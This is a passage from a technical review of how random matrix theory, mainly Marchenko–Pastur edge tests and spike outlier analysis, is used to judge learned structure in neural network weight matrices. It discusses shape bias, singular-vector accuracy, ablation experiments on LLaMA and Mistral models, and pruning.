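| 11,008 × 4,096 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| 512 × 100 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 4,096 × 64 | 0.016 | 10.6 |

The first two shapes are those of the attention and feed-forward matrices in LLaMA-7B. The feed-forward matrices would appear to be of lower quality even before training. Square noise also gives an exponent close to 2, which *SETOL* associates with ideal learning, so an exponent near 2 is not evidence of learning unless a power law fits the tail.

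Hu and colleagues remove this bias by computing the exponent from blocks of one fixed aspect ratio. With square blocks, a noise matrix of any shape gives an exponent of about 2.1, so differences between layers cannot come from shape alone.

Their tests on LLaMA-7B show how much of the improvement comes from shape. With blocks of 4,096 by 4,096, the attention matrices stay whole and only the feed-forward matrices are divided. With 80% of the weights removed, perplexity still fell from 96.0 to between 82.6 and 89.6, depending on the number of blocks. Blocks of 2,000 by 2,000 gave the best result, 79.4. Blocks of 500 by 500 gave 88.1 to 99.2, little better than no correction, so a fixed ratio is not enough if the blocks are too small.

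The practical gains are mostly modest. With the same pruning method at 70% sparsity, perplexity fell from 18.66 to 18.53, well within the variation between runs. At 80%, average accuracy on seven language tasks rose from 36.6% to 37.5%. Using the blocks in TempBalance raised the average accuracy of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. In a model that simulates fluid flow, the blocks reduced the error by 5.7%.

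The most direct evidence of shape bias comes from layers that TempBalance normally leaves out, many of which are long and narrow. When Hu and colleagues included these layers in VGG19, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.2% with the original exponents but did not fall with the block-based ones.

The exponent depends on more than a layer's shape. In Martin and Mahoney's survey, the first fully connected layers of the VGG models are the most elongated, at 25,088 by 4,096, yet their exponents are only 2.0 to 2.3. The less elongated final layers have exponents of 2.1 to 3.0.

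### Limits of spectral surveys

Surveys are most informative when they compare matrices of the same shape within one model, such as the query and attention-output matrices. They are much less useful for measuring quality. Prakash and Martin note that layers rarely follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even in poorly trained networks, so a departure from it does not show that a model learned well.

A poor fit may also come from unequal row variances rather than learned directions. A survey of released models could routinely include a control that shuffles the entries within each row, since this requires only the final weights.

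The number of models in a survey can also overstate the evidence, because many released models are modified copies of the same pretrained one. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training after pretraining barely changes the spectra, so ten fine-tuned versions of Llama with the same heavy tail are closer to one observation than to ten.

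## What a value outside the bulk establishes

If σ is accurate, a singular value well above the upper edge rules out noise with independent entries of equal variance. Many papers go further and treat such a value as a learned feature that the network relies on. That reading combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the edge test |
|---|---|
| The matrix is not the fitted noise | An estimate of σ that works on known matrices |
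| The departure came from training | The starting weights, or reliable knowledge of how the developer generated them |
| The component helps on new data | Accuracy on new examples with and without it |
| The network uses the component | The damage from removing it, compared with removing something of similar size |
| Its singular vector is an interpretable feature | A vector that is mostly signal and well separated from others, and a test of what the direction represents |

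The edge test addresses only the first claim. A researcher who has the starting weights can check the second by running the same test on them to see whether the outlier was already there. An outlier that appeared during training may still not reflect anything in the data. Units that receive larger gradients accumulate more gradient noise, which makes the rows unequal and can push singular values past the edge. The correlation traps of Prakash and Martin also arose during training, but they became more common as test accuracy fell.

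Structure that a network learned from its data may be useless on new examples. The network that Loftus trained on shuffled labels had far more singular values above the initial edge than the one trained on true labels, yet it did no better than guessing on new images. Removing a component and measuring accuracy on both training and new examples would help distinguish useful structure from memorization. If the component only stores memorized examples, removing it should lower training accuracy but barely change accuracy on new examples.

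### How much of a singular vector is signal

Suppose a trained matrix really is noise plus one learned spike. The outlier's singular vectors match the spike's directions only in part, because the noise tilts them. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi calculate the match as a squared cosine, which is the share of the measured vector's squared length that lies along the true direction. With the strength θ in units of σ√N, the squared cosine for the singular vector with M components (the short side of the matrix) is

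1 − β(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + β)),

and for the vector with N components it is

1 − (β + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1)).

Both are zero at the spike threshold, θ = β^(1/4). For β = 1/2 they give these values:

| Strength θ | Singular value above the edge by | Match, short side | Match, long side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (threshold) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
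| 3 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The row for θ = 1 shows that a singular value can be statistically significant even when its singular vectors are mostly noise. In a 4,096 by 2,048 matrix, this singular value is 1.5% above the edge, or almost ten fluctuation scales, so its p-value is far below one in a million. But noise makes up two thirds of the squared length of the short-side vector and three quarters for the long-side vector, so an interpretation of either vector would mostly describe noise.

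The difference in accuracy between input and output singular vectors matters when a researcher wants to know which inputs a layer responds to. The input vectors are the more accurate of the two when the layer has more outputs than inputs, and the less accurate when it has fewer.

Nishikawa and colleagues compare thresholds using a score based on the short-side formula, but in their notation the score describes long-side vectors, for which it is too optimistic. The formulas also assume that the spike is independent of the noise, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

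### Learned directions of similar strength

When several learned directions have similar strengths, the singular vectors mix them. For example, a layer might learn one input direction for plural nouns and another, equally strong, for the past tense. Any rotation of the two directions within their plane describes the learned part equally well, so the noise determines which rotation the decomposition returns. One measured vector might be the sum of the two directions and the other their difference, and neither would correspond to a single grammatical property. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi therefore state their result for equal spikes in terms of the joint span. The formulas above give the share of each measured vector that lies in that span, but not its direction within the span.

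Noise can mix two spikes even if their strengths aren't exactly equal, because it couples them by roughly σ. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, spikes of 200σ and 201σ would mix strongly, while spikes of 200σ and 250σ would stay almost separate.

Mixing becomes more likely as the number of learned directions grows, because their strengths lie closer together. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (Shmalo, 2026) proves results for the case where the number of spikes grows with the matrix. The theory still predicts how many outliers a cluster of spikes produces and where they lie, but it recovers the directions only as a group. A researcher who finds ten outliers close together should therefore study the ten-dimensional subspace they span before interpreting any single vector in it.

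If the learned directions make up a fixed share of the spectrum, they also change the bulk. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) analyses many spikes of equal strength. Strong spikes form a separate continuous band above the noise, while weaker ones merge with the bulk and reshape it. The paper's leading-order formula gives a separation threshold of about 79σ for each of 41 equal spikes in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix (1% of the spectrum), compared with 64σ for a single spike. A matrix can therefore have dozens of fairly strong learned directions without showing a gap above the bulk.

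Even without noise, singular vectors can fail to match the features a network has learned, because singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other and features need not be. Suppose a layer maps two input features, 60 degrees apart, to perpendicular outputs with strength 1 each. The larger singular value, 1.22, belongs to the sum of the two features and the smaller, 0.71, to their difference, so neither singular vector matches either feature.

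### Large singular values with little effect

A layer's response to an input x along one singular direction is the singular value s times the component of x along v, the corresponding input vector. Averaged over the inputs that the layer actually receives, the squared length of the output is

E‖Wx‖² = Σ sᵢ² E[(vᵢᵀx)²].

A singular value of 10 whose input component is typically 0.01 contributes a typical output of 0.1, a tenth of what a singular value of 1 contributes when its input component is typically 1. The weights contain only the singular values. To get the input components, a researcher has to record the layer's inputs, as Staats and colleagues did, and measure the size of each input's component along v.

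Rescaling can even create a huge outlier without changing what a network does. Llama models multiply each coordinate of a normalized input by a learned number, called a gain, before applying the query, key and value matrices. Multiplying the same column in all three matrices by 10 and dividing the corresponding gain by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But if the query matrix was 4,096 by 4,096 noise, its largest singular value rises from about 128σ to about 643σ, five times the edge. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by multiplying each column by its gain before testing the matrix.

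The same caution applies to the large columns that Dewage and colleagues found in released models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the column for coordinate 2,533 is unusually large in the query matrix of all 32 layers and in the key matrix of 12. A small gain probably doesn't fully explain this, because it should enlarge the value column too, and that column stands out in only one layer. Dewage and colleagues suggest that such coordinates are privileged channels for communication between layers, but they did not test what information coordinate 2,533 carries, so it remains only a candidate for interpretation.

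A large output can also have little effect if later layers suppress it. In their 2026 paper on pruning (removing weights to make a network smaller), Berlyand and colleagues derive a condition that accounts for this. They apply the removed part of a layer to the layer's actual input and multiply the result by a bound on how much the later layers can amplify it. The product limits how far any class score can move, so it depends on the input and the later layers as well as on the size of the removed singular values. If the correct class leads by more than twice this limit, the prediction cannot change, because at worst its score falls by the limit and a rival's rises by the same amount. Berlyand and colleagues use the condition as a guide for pruning transformers but do not claim to have verified it for a complete transformer.

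### Removing singular values from language models

The direct way to test whether a network uses a component is to remove it and measure the damage, which is called ablation. Dewage and colleagues set singular values to zero in the attention matrices of four language models. In Mistral-7B they removed every value above their threshold. In the LLaMA models they removed randomly chosen values below it, as many as there were above it (75% as many for LLaMA-1-7B). They then measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of the physical world.

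| Model and matrices | Values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention matrices | 112,458 above | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, all attention matrices | 139,423 below | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 | 0.793 → 0.791 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention matrices | 186,273 below | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output matrices | 47,676 below | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 | 0.812 → 0.797 |
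| LLaMA-3-8B, value matrices | 7,013 below | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |
| Guessing | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Removing the values above the threshold lowered Mistral-7B's scores on all three tests almost to chance. Removing values below it usually lowered them much less, even when more values were removed. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers encode a dominant part of what the models have learned, though not all of it.

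Two confounds weaken the comparison. No model received both treatments, so differences between Mistral and LLaMA could account for part of the gap. The treatments also removed matching numbers of values of different sizes. In Mistral-7B, the removed values held between 44% and 88% of the squared norm, depending on the matrix type. In LLaMA-2-7B, a random choice of that many values below the threshold removes about 7% to 11% of the squared norm on average. Removing the larger share would do more damage in almost any network.

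The threshold also lies well inside the bulk, below the true noise edge, because the estimate of σ uses the wrong constant. About 34% of all singular values in Mistral's attention matrices are above it. The experiment shows that Mistral-7B needs the top third of its spectrum, but not how much of the damage came from removing the values above the true edge.

In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the 7,013 removed singular values were about a fifth of the total. All of them were below the threshold, and therefore also below the corrected edge, yet removing them reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. This is good evidence that a network can depend heavily on singular values that an edge test classifies as noise.

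Size may again be part of the explanation. The values below the threshold hold 57% of the squared norm of these matrices, so the random choice removed about 15% of it, compared with about 8% for the output matrices. Each value head in LLaMA-3-8B also serves four query heads, which spreads any damage. But these reasons don't explain why PIQA fell by only 0.033. MMLU is usually scored by the letter the model gives as its answer, while the other two tests compare the probabilities of complete answers. The damaged model may have lost the ability to connect answers with letters, either instead of its knowledge or along with it. MMLU accuracy fell to between 0.246 and 0.265 in all four groups of subjects, which fits this explanation. Dewage and colleagues also tried only one random selection and acknowledge that a fuller study would average over several.

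A better experiment would use one model and a corrected edge. It would compare removing values above the edge with removing randomly selected values below it that change the layer's output by the same amount, and would repeat the random selection several times.

Removing a component can badly damage a network even if the component was never learned. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, keeping the first two layers of one frozen at their random starting weights. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then set singular values in the first two layers of each network to zero until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its frozen layers contained nothing learned, but its later layers had learned to work with their particular random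 outputs. Heavy damage from an ablation therefore shows only that the network depends on the removed component.

### Pruning by the Marchenko–Pastur edge

Pruning offers a test from the other side. If everything below the edge were noise, removing it should do no harm.

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, tried setting small singular values to zero in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. In the base model, about 89% of the singular values were below the fitted edge on average. Removing small singular values "significantly degraded" performance, so they left this step out of their method. Instead, they used the edge to guide the removal of small entries from the singular vectors and the weight matrices. This removed 30% to 50% of the parameters and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage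 point.

In the 2026 paper, Berlyand and colleagues compared several methods on ViT-B/16, which had 85.11% accuracy before pruning. Every method included brief further training after pruning.

| Method | Half the weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Prune the part below the edge directly | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Remove too many weights, then restore the most useful | 83.27% | 77.94% |

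The edge helps at high levels of pruning, but when only 10% or 15% of the weights were removed, deleting the smallest ones worked about equally well. Berlyand and colleagues say that directly removing the part below the edge is too coarse for modern vision transformers, and they do not claim that all of it is noise. Their best methods use the Marchenko–Pastur fit mainly to decide how much to prune from each layer. The last method also restores weights, so its advantage cannot be credited to the edge alone.

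These results show that the edge is a useful guide for compression, but they are weak evidence about which directions are learned. A network that recovers its accuracy after further training may have relearned what the pruning removed. Using the edge can also improve a pruning method simply because it leads the method to prune different layers by different amounts.

### Learning without outliers

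Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that perfectly copies a random teacher. The student has learned everything there was to learn, yet its weights pass the noise test as easily as an untrained network's. In the simplest case, the student ends up with the teacher's weights, perhaps with its hidden units in a different order. Reordering units does not change the singular values, so the student's matrices have the same spectrum as the teacher's random ones.

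More sensitive spectral tests would not help, because the student's matrix is a sample from the null model. Subtracting the starting weights would not help either. If the student started from independent noise of the same variance, the difference is also noise, with variance 2σ². Detecting what the student has learned requires comparing its outputs with the teacher's.

Real data do not come from random teachers, and Thamm and colleagues argue that the test works well for image classification because the rules in the images can be stored in a low-rank matrix. They leave open how far this extends to other tasks. The random-teacher example is still a reason not to assume that the bulk holds no information, especially when a task's solution may have no low-rank form.

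The lazily trained networks of Thamm and colleagues are a less artificial case. Their weights barely moved during training and still matched the noise predictions. One of these networks classified 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained network. When Thamm and colleagues reset its second hidden layer to the starting weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%. Training had therefore changed that layer in a way that raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the test of the final matrix could not detect the change.

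Unlike in the random-teacher example, subtracting the starting weights helped here. The difference between the final and initial matrices did not have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, and the singular vectors for its largest singular values were clearly not random. The final matrix did contain a learned part, but it was too small to stand out against the starting noise.
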